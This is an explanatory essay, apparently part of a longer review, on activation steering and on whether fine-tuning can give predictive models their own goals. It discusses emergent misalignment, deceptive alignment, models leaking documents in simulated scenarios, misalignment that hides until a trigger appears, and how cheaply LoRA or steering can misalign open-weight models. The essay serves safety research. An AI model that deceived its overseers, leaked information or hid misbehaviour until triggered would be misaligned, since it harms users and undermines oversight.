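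The simulated experiments used OpenVLA, a model with 7 billion weights, on ten long tasks such as putting objects into containers. Each edit changed a group of 10 or 20 activations, at one of several strengths. On average, the arm moved 27.73 per cent further with the "fast" groups than with the "slow" ones. This compares two edits, so it doesn't show how much either one changed the unedited model's movement. The difference ranged from 148.54 per cent in the best setting to almost nothing, or slightly in the wrong direction, in the worst.

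The team also tested a smaller model, π₀-FAST, on a real arm. It could not do the tasks without some training on that arm, so they fine-tuned it on 75 recordings of the arm putting a toy penguin into a basket. The arm lifted the penguin low in a third of these, to a medium height in another third and high in the rest, all with the same instruction. Another 120 recordings, of the arm putting a toy seal onto a plate, varied the speed in the same way. The model had therefore seen every height and speed in training, but without labels for them.

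Setting six "low" activations to 10 produced the lowest movements over ten runs per condition, and the "slow" edit produced the slowest. The "high" and "fast" edits had results similar to no edit. Häon and colleagues suggest that the model may already represent its normal movement as high and fast, which would also fit the cheese vector's one-sided effect. Random edits changed little. Adding the word "low" or "slow" to the instruction had a weaker effect than steering, perhaps because the fine-tuning had used the same instruction at every height and speed.

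In the speed test, the team ran every edited model on the same camera images to compare all the conditions fairly, but carried out only the unedited model's movements. They measured the movements the edited models would have made, so the arm never completed the task slowly.

None of these edits changed the target. The arm was still meant to put the penguin in the basket, and the edits affected how it carried the penguin. They persist across instructions for as long as the activations are held at their new values, but "move slowly" describes a way of acting, not an outcome. Retargeting the arm would require changing "basket" to "plate" inside the model and testing whether the arm could reach a plate in a new position. A user can request the same change by typing a new instruction, which is how these models normally receive their targets.

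### Edits that failed in a text maze

The model in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), gpt-oss-20b, also receives its target as text. It is an open model from OpenAI that writes out its reasoning before it answers. It had to walk through a 9 by 9 grid drawn in characters, collect a key, open a door and reach a goal. At every step it saw the whole grid, reasoned for typically about 1,480 tokens, and then chose left, right, up or down.

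Okcu and colleagues studied why the model makes bad moves. They trained probes on its activations to estimate its "beliefs" about its situation, and inferred its values from its moves. The belief-action gap is the difference in expected value, under those estimates, between the best move and the move the model chose. Suppose the probes give a probability of 0.8 that the model is on square A and 0.2 that it is on square B. Going up is worth 3 from A and 1 from B, and going left is worth 1 from A and 4 from B. Up has an expected value of 2.6 and left has 1.6, so a model that goes left has a gap of 1.

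The average gap fell from 0.467 before the model reasoned to 0.268 afterwards, even though the probes read its position less precisely by then. The reasoning seems to have helped it act on what it knew. The exact gap figures are not very reliable, because the estimated values predicted the model's moves only 29.2 per cent of the time before reasoning and 45.2 per cent after it, and guessing among four moves would be right 25 per cent of the time. In three examples, though, the gap is clear without any estimates, because the model correctly reported a wall in one direction and then walked into it.

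The team then tried to control the model's next move by editing its activations over up to the last 12 tokens of its reasoning. This was a reasonable place to intervene because a classifier could predict from the activations there how firmly the model had settled on a move.

| Edit | Moves changed to the intended one |
|---|---|
| Add a steering direction for a chosen move | 3.6% |
| Add a random direction of the same size | 3.6% |
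| Replace a small part of the activations with those from a case with another move | 0% |
| Replace all the activations of the 12 tokens with those from such a case | 20.8% |

The steering direction did no better than a random disturbance. Editing the text worked far better. When Okcu and colleagues placed the start of the reasoning from one decision after the grid from another, the model gave the move from the transplanted reasoning a probability of 0.60 to 0.67, and the move that suited the actual grid 0.13 to 0.17. Adding one sentence claiming that the model's second-choice move was correct always changed its choice when the model had been less than 70 per cent sure, and changed it 62.5 per cent of the time when the model had been at least 95 per cent sure. Adding a neutral sentence changed the choice about one time in ten.

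The edit aimed to change a single step in a maze, the nearest target possible, and still failed. Okcu and colleagues caution that they know of no steering direction that works on this model, so they had no positive control. If they had first steered something easy, such as the language of the answer, the failure on moves would be stronger evidence that moves in particular are hard to steer. Without that control, the failure could be due to their method, the tokens they chose or the model itself.

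Two features of the test may have made success unlikely. The classifier predicted how decided the model was, and the activations that encode confidence may differ from those that encode the choice between left and right. The edit also covered only the last dozen tokens. The model usually settles on a move about halfway through its reasoning, then repeats or checks it for hundreds of tokens, so it could recover the old choice from the unedited text. This fits the earlier point that a model that reasons in writing keeps at least part of its target in the text.

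### How reliable steering is

The same method can work on one kind of information and fail on another within a single model. Jacopin tried six standard editing methods on rhymes in Gemma 2 2B, and none succeeded. One of them, adding the difference between two sets of activations, did work on facts. With prompts about France and Germany, it changed the answer from "Paris" to "Berlin" with a probability of 39.3 per cent. With rhymes, the probability stayed below 0.5 per cent for each of the 20 groups tested.

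Even with facts, a push had no effect until it reached about 1.2 times the difference between the two sets of activations. The later layers cancelled smaller pushes within a layer or two. So finding no effect at one strength may just mean the push was too weak, though too strong a push risks incoherent output.

A failed edit is also weak evidence that the model lacks what the experimenter was looking for. Jacopin first argued that only transcoder features could reveal planned rhymes. Jacopin then limited the claim to the six methods tested, because Maar and colleagues had changed rhymes with plain steering vectors. The two studies use different prompts, edit different tokens and choose the layer differently, and it isn't clear which difference matters most.

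The reported success rates are probably somewhat inflated. For each model and pair of rhymes, Maar and colleagues used the layer and token where steering had the largest effect, and Häon and colleagues selected activations by hand for the real arm. Anyone steering a model in practice would also have to make these choices, and would need examples with known answers to make them well. Even then, steering vectors do not always work on new inputs.

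These success rates matter more when reaching the target takes more steps. Suppose an edit makes the model choose the right word 70 per cent of the time, as in Haiku's poems, and a longer task depends on ten such choices. If each succeeds independently, all ten go right only about 3 per cent of the time. An edit that set one lasting target would avoid this, because the model would make the ten choices itself. None of the experiments on poems, chess, robots or the text maze produced such an edit. Narrow fine-tuning is more likely to produce one because its effects last.

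## Whether predictive search is one small update away from pursuing outcomes

A model that predicts what goal-seeking people do may already contain most of what a goal-seeking agent needs, so some people suspect that a small update to its weights could give it a lasting goal of its own.

### What the claim is

Training adjusts a predictive model to minimise the negative log-probability of its data. For a text of n tokens, this loss is

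loss = −log p(x₁) − log p(x₂ | x₁) − … − log p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

where p(x₂ | x₁) is the probability the model gives to the second token after seeing the first. With natural logarithms, a token that the model gave a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss, and one that it gave 0.1 adds 2.30.

For the model that predicts walks on the 5 by 5 grid, predictive search amounts to this calculation:

p(step | record) = sum over targets of p(target | record) × p(step | record, target)

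Suppose a walker is at (3,3). Given the record, the probability is 0.8 that she is heading for the bottom-right corner, (5,1), and 0.2 that she is heading for the top-right corner, (5,5). If walkers are equally likely to take either of the two steps that bring them closer to their corner, the model predicts right with probability 0.5, down with 0.4 and up with 0.1.

The claim is that a small update can replace the estimate p(target | record) with one fixed target and leave the rest of the calculation unchanged. With the target fixed at (5,5), the model gives right and up a probability of 0.5 each at (3,3). A robot that carries out the model's predictions then heads for the corner as an agent would, although the update added no information about grids.

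### Why the step might be small

Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, give reasons for and against the claim that predictive search is one small update away from pursuing outcomes. They propose using language models purely as predictors, for example by asking for the text that a careful human researcher would write. Despite their warnings, they are fairly hopeful about predictors, and they consider this the safest known way to get human-level or slightly better work out of such models.

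A model that predicts human writing well has to predict people with long-term aims, so Hubinger and colleagues expect it to contain machinery for long-term planning, even if it uses that machinery only to predict. They add that a predictor needs to plan how it uses its own computation. For example, a model asked for tomorrow's posts on an internet forum cannot simulate the whole world, so it has to choose which parts to work out in detail. Once this machinery exists, they think gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the weights, might fairly easily repurpose it to pursue outcomes.

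Narrow training data could make this easier. Suppose developers fine-tune the walk model only on walkers who go to (5,5). At (3,3), the original model's average loss on these walkers is 1.50, because half of them go up, a move to which it gave a low probability. The loss falls to 0.69 for a model with a fixed target of (5,5), and also for a model that still infers targets but gives (5,5) a probability near 1 for every walker. Both models fit the training data equally well, so fine-tuning could produce either.

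According to Hubinger and colleagues, reinforcement learning on a pretrained model may add to the pressure toward pursuing outcomes, because the model then only has to imitate one helpful character, and gradient descent might remove everything except that character's planning.

### Why training on varied text resists it

Ordinary prediction training penalises a model for using a fixed target. In the example at (3,3), the model that infers targets has an average loss of 0.94. If the model with the fixed target keeps a 1 per cent probability for "down" and splits the rest between right and up, its average loss is 2.26. Continued training on varied walks would push it back towards inferring targets.

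A model with some other goal could avoid this penalty by predicting well so that training doesn't change its goal. Alignment researchers call this deceptive alignment. Hubinger and colleagues argue that a model whose goal is not some form of prediction must either do this or lose accuracy.

Hubinger and colleagues think pretraining gives a model less reason to be deceptive than most kinds of training. A model that already understands the world would still need many bits to specify a goal like "satisfy human preferences", but few to specify "predict what comes next", so it would save little by having a different simple goal. However, a predictor must also specify what it is predicting. They compare a language model's data to the output of a camera, where the camera is everything that happens between an event in the world and its appearance in the training text. The model needs a rule for extending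 this camera to new cases, such as "whatever appears on these websites from 2015 to 2022". A deceptive model could leave out the rule and work out at run time which output would bring it the most power. It is unclear which version takes fewer bits, and they suggest collecting data as simply as possible to help the honest predictor.

Pretraining also doesn't reward a model for influencing the future, because the next word in a training text is the same whatever the model predicts. A model that optimized its accuracy over a whole conversation might start counting "1, 2, 3" to make later words easy to predict, but this wouldn't improve its accuracy in pretraining. Pursuing later results is therefore an extra change that gradient descent would have to make. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Hubinger recalls that in early 2024 he gave a 5 to 10 per cent chance that scaling up pretraining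 would, by itself, cause catastrophic misalignment.

These arguments are weaker once someone fine-tunes the model, because the training usually no longer includes the varied text that penalised a fixed target.

### What has to hold

A fine-tuned predictor would become an agent with a new target only if all of the following were true:

- The network stores the target separately enough that a small update can replace it.
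- The search can propose good plans for the new target and recognise them.
- The plan that the search chooses determines what the model outputs.
- The target stays the same when the context changes.
- The model chooses outputs for their results in the world, and not for what happens next in the text it is predicting.

The formula has a separate term for the target, but a real network may not keep the target separate. Hubinger and colleagues argue that a capable language model simulates more than a single author, because what people write depends on the world around them. A model that predicts a novel has to track several characters who want different things, and one that predicts a chess record has to track two players with opposite aims. Replacing one of these targets would change the behaviour of only one character or player.

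The rule for choosing outputs would have to change as well, because an edit that changed only the target would leave the model predicting someone who has that target. Hubinger and colleagues compare models using a scheme in which a predictor outputs whatever it considers most likely to come next, while an agent picks the output that leads to the best result for its objective. They expect both rules to be short, so changing the rule may not take a large update.

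The objection that a search's heuristics serve only its old target is probably weaker for language models than for Stockfish, because language models learn from human writing, which covers nearly every kind of goal. Hubinger and colleagues expect a model that predicts humans to have human planning skills but not to exceed what any conceivable human could do. They also point out that people break problems into parts that suit people, and a model may find different parts hard. A retargeted predictor might therefore plan like a capable person, but with methods that don't suit its own strengths and weaknesses.

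Even a good plan may not reach the output. In the chess network that seemed to lose solutions it had found, move preferences overrode the look-ahead. A language model's output also depends on much besides the plan, because the loss counts every token, including choices of synonym, grammar and formatting. Retargeting the wrong search would not help either. If an update gave a new target to the planning that manages the model's own computation, the model would attend to different things and perhaps predict worse, but its words would not serve the target.

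The context can also pull a language-model agent away from its assigned target. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, found that recent models largely kept to their objective even under adversarial pressure, but often drifted when their context already contained the record of a weaker agent. Of the models tested, only GPT-5.1 was consistently resilient. A predictor could be expected to drift like this, since a record of an agent drifting is evidence that the drift will continue. The objectives in these tests were not set by a small weight update, which might fix a target more firmly.

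Results in the predicted text can differ from results in the world. Suppose the walk model also writes the log of the robot's position. If its target is only a position described in the text, it can reach that target by writing that the robot has arrived at (5,5), whereas a model that pursues the outcome has to get the robot there. Hubinger and colleagues expect that a pure predictor would never turn the world into a supercomputer to improve its predictions, unless it was predicting an agent that would do so.

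That exception matters when developers connect a model to email, code or a robot, because the predicted agent's actions then have real effects. The tools also write their results into the context, so the text the model is predicting becomes partly a record of real events. A predictor connected this way could do much of what an agent does without any update, for as long as the context keeps the same character going.

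### Fine-tuning on insecure code

The best-known experiments on small updates to language models began in 2025, when Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that had security holes and no warning about them. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, for example by praising dictators or recommending crimes. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* notes that it differs from an ordinary jailbreak because the model can still refuse direct requests for harmful help.

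A second model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that Betley and colleagues found 20 per cent of answers misaligned on eight selected questions, but only 6 per cent on 48 questions they had fixed in advance. The effect largely disappeared when the training data presented the same code as material for a security course.

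One explanation is that the model infers what kind of person would write such answers. Code with hidden security holes suggests a malicious author, whereas the same code in a security course suggests a teacher. Suppose the original model gives odds of 1 to 999 that the character it is writing is malicious, and fine-tuning multiplies those odds by 250. The odds become 250 to 999, so about a fifth of its answers come from the malicious character. If a new context then shifts the odds 100-fold towards a harmless character, the share falls to about 0.25 per cent, whereas a fixed target would not change with context in this way.

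Later experiments mostly support the idea of a change in character. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI reproduced the effect with bad advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. For each field, they generated 6,000 questions and fine-tuned GPT-4o on incorrect answers. When asked for quick ways to make money, one model trained only on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting money. Fine-tuning on correct answers to the same questions did not produce the effect.

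The OpenAI researchers compared the model's activations before and after fine-tuning, using a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features. They found ten features that strongly controlled misalignment. Strengthening the most important one, which they named "toxic persona", made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models.

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) reports a similar pattern in other models. Fine-tuning on bad advice strengthened features for sarcasm, manipulation, role-play and evading restrictions, and weakened features for refusal, empathy and the assistant's identity.

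Nadaf looked for the character in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open model with 14 billion weights, before any fine-tuning. The model read identical answers under two instructions, one describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and the other as carefully cautious. The difference in its activations gave a small set of directions. Nadaf then fine-tuned the model on bad advice. Removing those directions from its activations during fine-tuning reduced the share of misaligned answers from 27.7 per cent to zero, while removing random directions left it at 27.5 per cent. When Nadaf added the directions to the original model at increasing strengths, the share of misaligned answers reached 45.4 per cent.

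This is strong evidence that the character already existed in the model. The result from removing the directions has a serious weakness, though, because the model also stopped learning to give the bad advice. The edit may have prevented it from learning to play any reckless adviser. Nadaf's own runs on code also did not reproduce the contrast between insecure code and its educational version. Between 1.8 and 5.2 per cent of answers were misaligned after training on insecure code, compared with 4.5 to 8.0 per cent after training on the educational version.

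### How small the update can be

Many developers fine-tune large models with low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and trains a restricted change that is added to them. A rank-1 change to a 1,000 by 1,000 grid of weights is made by multiplying each number in one list of 1,000 by each number in another. If the lists begin (1, 2, …) and (3, 0, …), the changes in the top-left corner of the grid are 3 and 0 in the first row, and 6 and 0 in the second. So 2,000 numbers determine a million changes. A rank-64 change uses 128,000 numbers and can fit the training data more closely.

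In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on the insecure code of Betley and colleagues, using LoRA adapters of different ranks. For each rank, they collected 800 answers to eight questions unrelated to code.

| LoRA rank | Misaligned answers | Coherent answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.4% | 79% |
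| 8 | 7.4% | 86% |
| 32 | 5.1% | 92% |
| 64 | 1.3% | 93% |

The most restricted change had the broadest effect on behaviour, though it also made more answers incoherent. When Drake and Eberstadt let training change all the weights, only about 0.3 per cent of answers were misaligned. They suggest that a low-rank change has too little capacity to learn insecure coding as a separate skill, so training strengthens an existing character who would write such code. More capacity would let the model learn the skill without changing its character.

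This pattern does not hold for all models. If it did, it would support the claim that small updates can redirect a model, because the smallest update relied most on what the model already had. Models with 7 and 14 billion weights showed no peak at rank 1, with rates of at most about 2 per cent. Fine-tuning the 32-billion-weight model on bad medical advice made about 22 per cent of its answers misaligned, even when training could change all the weights. The size of the update therefore matters less than what the training data implies and what the model already represents.

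*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier work that produced the effect with a single rank-1 LoRA adapter, which changes just one part of the network. The change was small, but as with the transplant into the survival agent, it had to come from training, here on thousands of examples.

Two further studies complicate the idea that the switch is easy. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tried different learning schedules and found none that clearly kept the model better aligned while teaching it the narrow task equally well. The model's activations on the test questions before fine-tuning partly predicted how well aligned its answers would be afterwards, which fits the idea that fine-tuning draws on something already in the model. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that emergent misalignment was more fragile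 than earlier reports suggested, and sensitive to superficial properties of the training data. A few good examples seemed to realign a misaligned model almost immediately, but this was largely because they differed in length from the examples that had misaligned it. When the lengths matched, the models could switch repeatedly between aligned and misaligned behaviour.

### Answers or outcomes

The experiments on emergent misalignment mostly measured what models say. Wang and colleagues counted an answer as misaligned if it showed malicious intent to harm or control people, or promoted illegal or unethical acts. They deliberately excluded answers that only expressed a wish for more power. About one in nine of their 44 test prompts concerned power, such as asking what the model would do as ruler of the world, but the model's answers to these prompts are not attempts to gain power.

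*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) defines emergent misalignment as "coherent, goal-directed misbehavior" but measures it with 56 open-ended questions and a judge model. A model that recommends bank robbery in one answer gets the same score whether it is pursuing a goal or writing what a criminal would say.

The new test by Domingues and colleagues is much broader, with 3,202 items, eight open models and 13 fine-tuning datasets. It tracks eight kinds of bad behaviour, including toxic language, deception, discrimination and excessive agreement with the user. None of these behaviours requires a model to work towards a result over several steps. Models with almost the same overall rate of misaligned answers often differed a lot in which behaviours had increased, so similar rates don't show that models share a character, let alone a goal.

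The answers also depend heavily on the question. Nadaf's misaligned model gave at least one bad answer to 58 of 83 prompts and none to the other 25. On some prompts, almost half its answers were bad. This fits a character that some questions bring out more than others, but it does not rule out a fixed target, since many questions offer no opportunity to pursue one.

*Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* comes closest to testing actions. This 2026 study fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on synthetic records of a model using tools, then placed it in scenarios where it could leak information or blackmail someone. Leaking rose from 4.6 per cent of runs to about 24 per cent, but blackmail stayed below 3 per cent, and tests for scheming found none. The study concludes that the misalignment is narrow and appears only in specific settings.

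Leaking in a simulated office is an action with consequences, so this is better evidence than a judged answer. But the scenario implied a goal, "pro-American values", that gave the model a reason to leak. The fine-tuning may have made the model readier to act on a goal in its context without giving it one of its own. *AM-Bench* (2026), which tested ten leading models as agents without this fine-tuning, found that harmful actions also depended on the situation, and were close to zero when the scenario contained neither a threat to the model or its goal nor an opportunity for harm.

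A further question is whether a goal belongs to the model or to a character it simulates. Anthropic's *persona selection model* explains an AI assistant's behaviour as that of a character that the underlying model simulates. Anthropic considers both the view that the underlying model is like an operating system, which runs the character and has no aims for it, and the view that it has its own agency and plays the character for its own reasons. Anthropic is unsure how complete its account is, and leaves open whether training after the prediction stage also adds goals beyond producing plausible text.

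If the operating-system picture is right, fine-tuning on insecure code could produce a character who pursues outcomes, but a sufficiently different context should replace that character. If fine-tuning instead gives the model itself a target, that target should persist when the character changes.

The walk model would allow a cleaner test than emergent misalignment experiments, in which nobody specified a target before the fine-tuning and then checked whether the model reached it. After fine-tuning the walk model on walkers who go to (5,5), researchers could check whether it still steers there when the record plainly shows a walker going elsewhere. They could also add unfamiliar walls to test its skill, and let it write false entries in the robot's log to test whether it pursues the robot's actual position or only the logged one.

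### Aiming a system, or turning one

Easy retargeting could help developers. Hubinger and colleagues think people can steer predictors towards different targets, though they discuss many difficulties. Anthropic suggests designing new, positive characters for AI assistants and aligning the assistants to them. It describes the constitution it wrote for its model, Claude, as a step in this direction. This approach is an indirect version of Wentworth's plan. Developers would choose a character and rely on the model's understanding of what that character wants, instead of finding a target inside the network. Any mistakes in that understanding would carry over to the assistant.

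Some small changes to training seem to steer the character well. Drake and Eberstadt tested inoculation prompting, which adds an instruction during fine-tuning that makes the bad answers unsurprising. For example, if the instruction asks for insecure code, the code no longer suggests a malicious author. In their runs, inoculation prompting cut the rate of misaligned answers from 4.75 per cent to zero. Wang and colleagues removed the misalignment caused by insecure code by fine-tuning on 200 harmless examples. The length effect in *An Emergent Mirage* is a reason to check quick fixes like this.

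Changing a model's character is easier than giving it a particular one, however. Drake and Eberstadt found a direction in the activations that corresponds to the misaligned character. Pushing a model away from that direction while it trained on bad medical advice raised the rate of misaligned answers from about 24 to 50 per cent, though it might have been expected to lower it. They suggest that the best intervention depends on the training data. Developers therefore need to know much more to produce a particular character than to disturb the current one.

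Someone who wants to make a harmless model misaligned has fewer obstacles. Drake and Eberstadt needed eight large graphics processors to fine-tune all the weights of the 32-billion-weight model, but only one small machine for LoRA. When they trained on insecure code, LoRA was the method that spread the misalignment. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* reports that steering can cause misalignment without any fine-tuning. Both methods need access to the model, which anyone can have if the weights are public.

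The same thing can happen by accident. Developers who train a coding model on code they haven't checked for security holes could unknowingly run something like Betley and colleagues' experiment. Removing the obviously harmful examples may not be enough. In *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough*, the model leaked about as often after training on filtered records as on unfiltered ones. *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning* (2025) found that training language models on ordinary agent tasks, such as browsing websites and writing code, made them better at those tasks but less likely to refuse harmful instructions. A model that refuses less often will pursue more of the goals other people give it, though it has not acquired a goal of its own.

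Accidents of this kind can do harm whether or not the model pursues outcomes. An assistant that leaks documents in a quarter of the situations that invite it is dangerous even if it only imitates a disloyal employee. Whether the model pursues outcomes matters more for finding the problem. A changed character tends to show in answers to unrelated questions, which is how Betley and colleagues noticed it. A model with a fixed target could answer those questions normally and pursue the target only when it had an opportunity. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) warns that good behaviour becomes a weaker sign of alignment as systems become more capable, because behaving well can also serve a bad goal. Character changes can be hidden too. Domingues and colleagues cite work in which some attempts to remove emergent misalignment left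 models that passed the standard tests but became misaligned again when the context contained a trigger.
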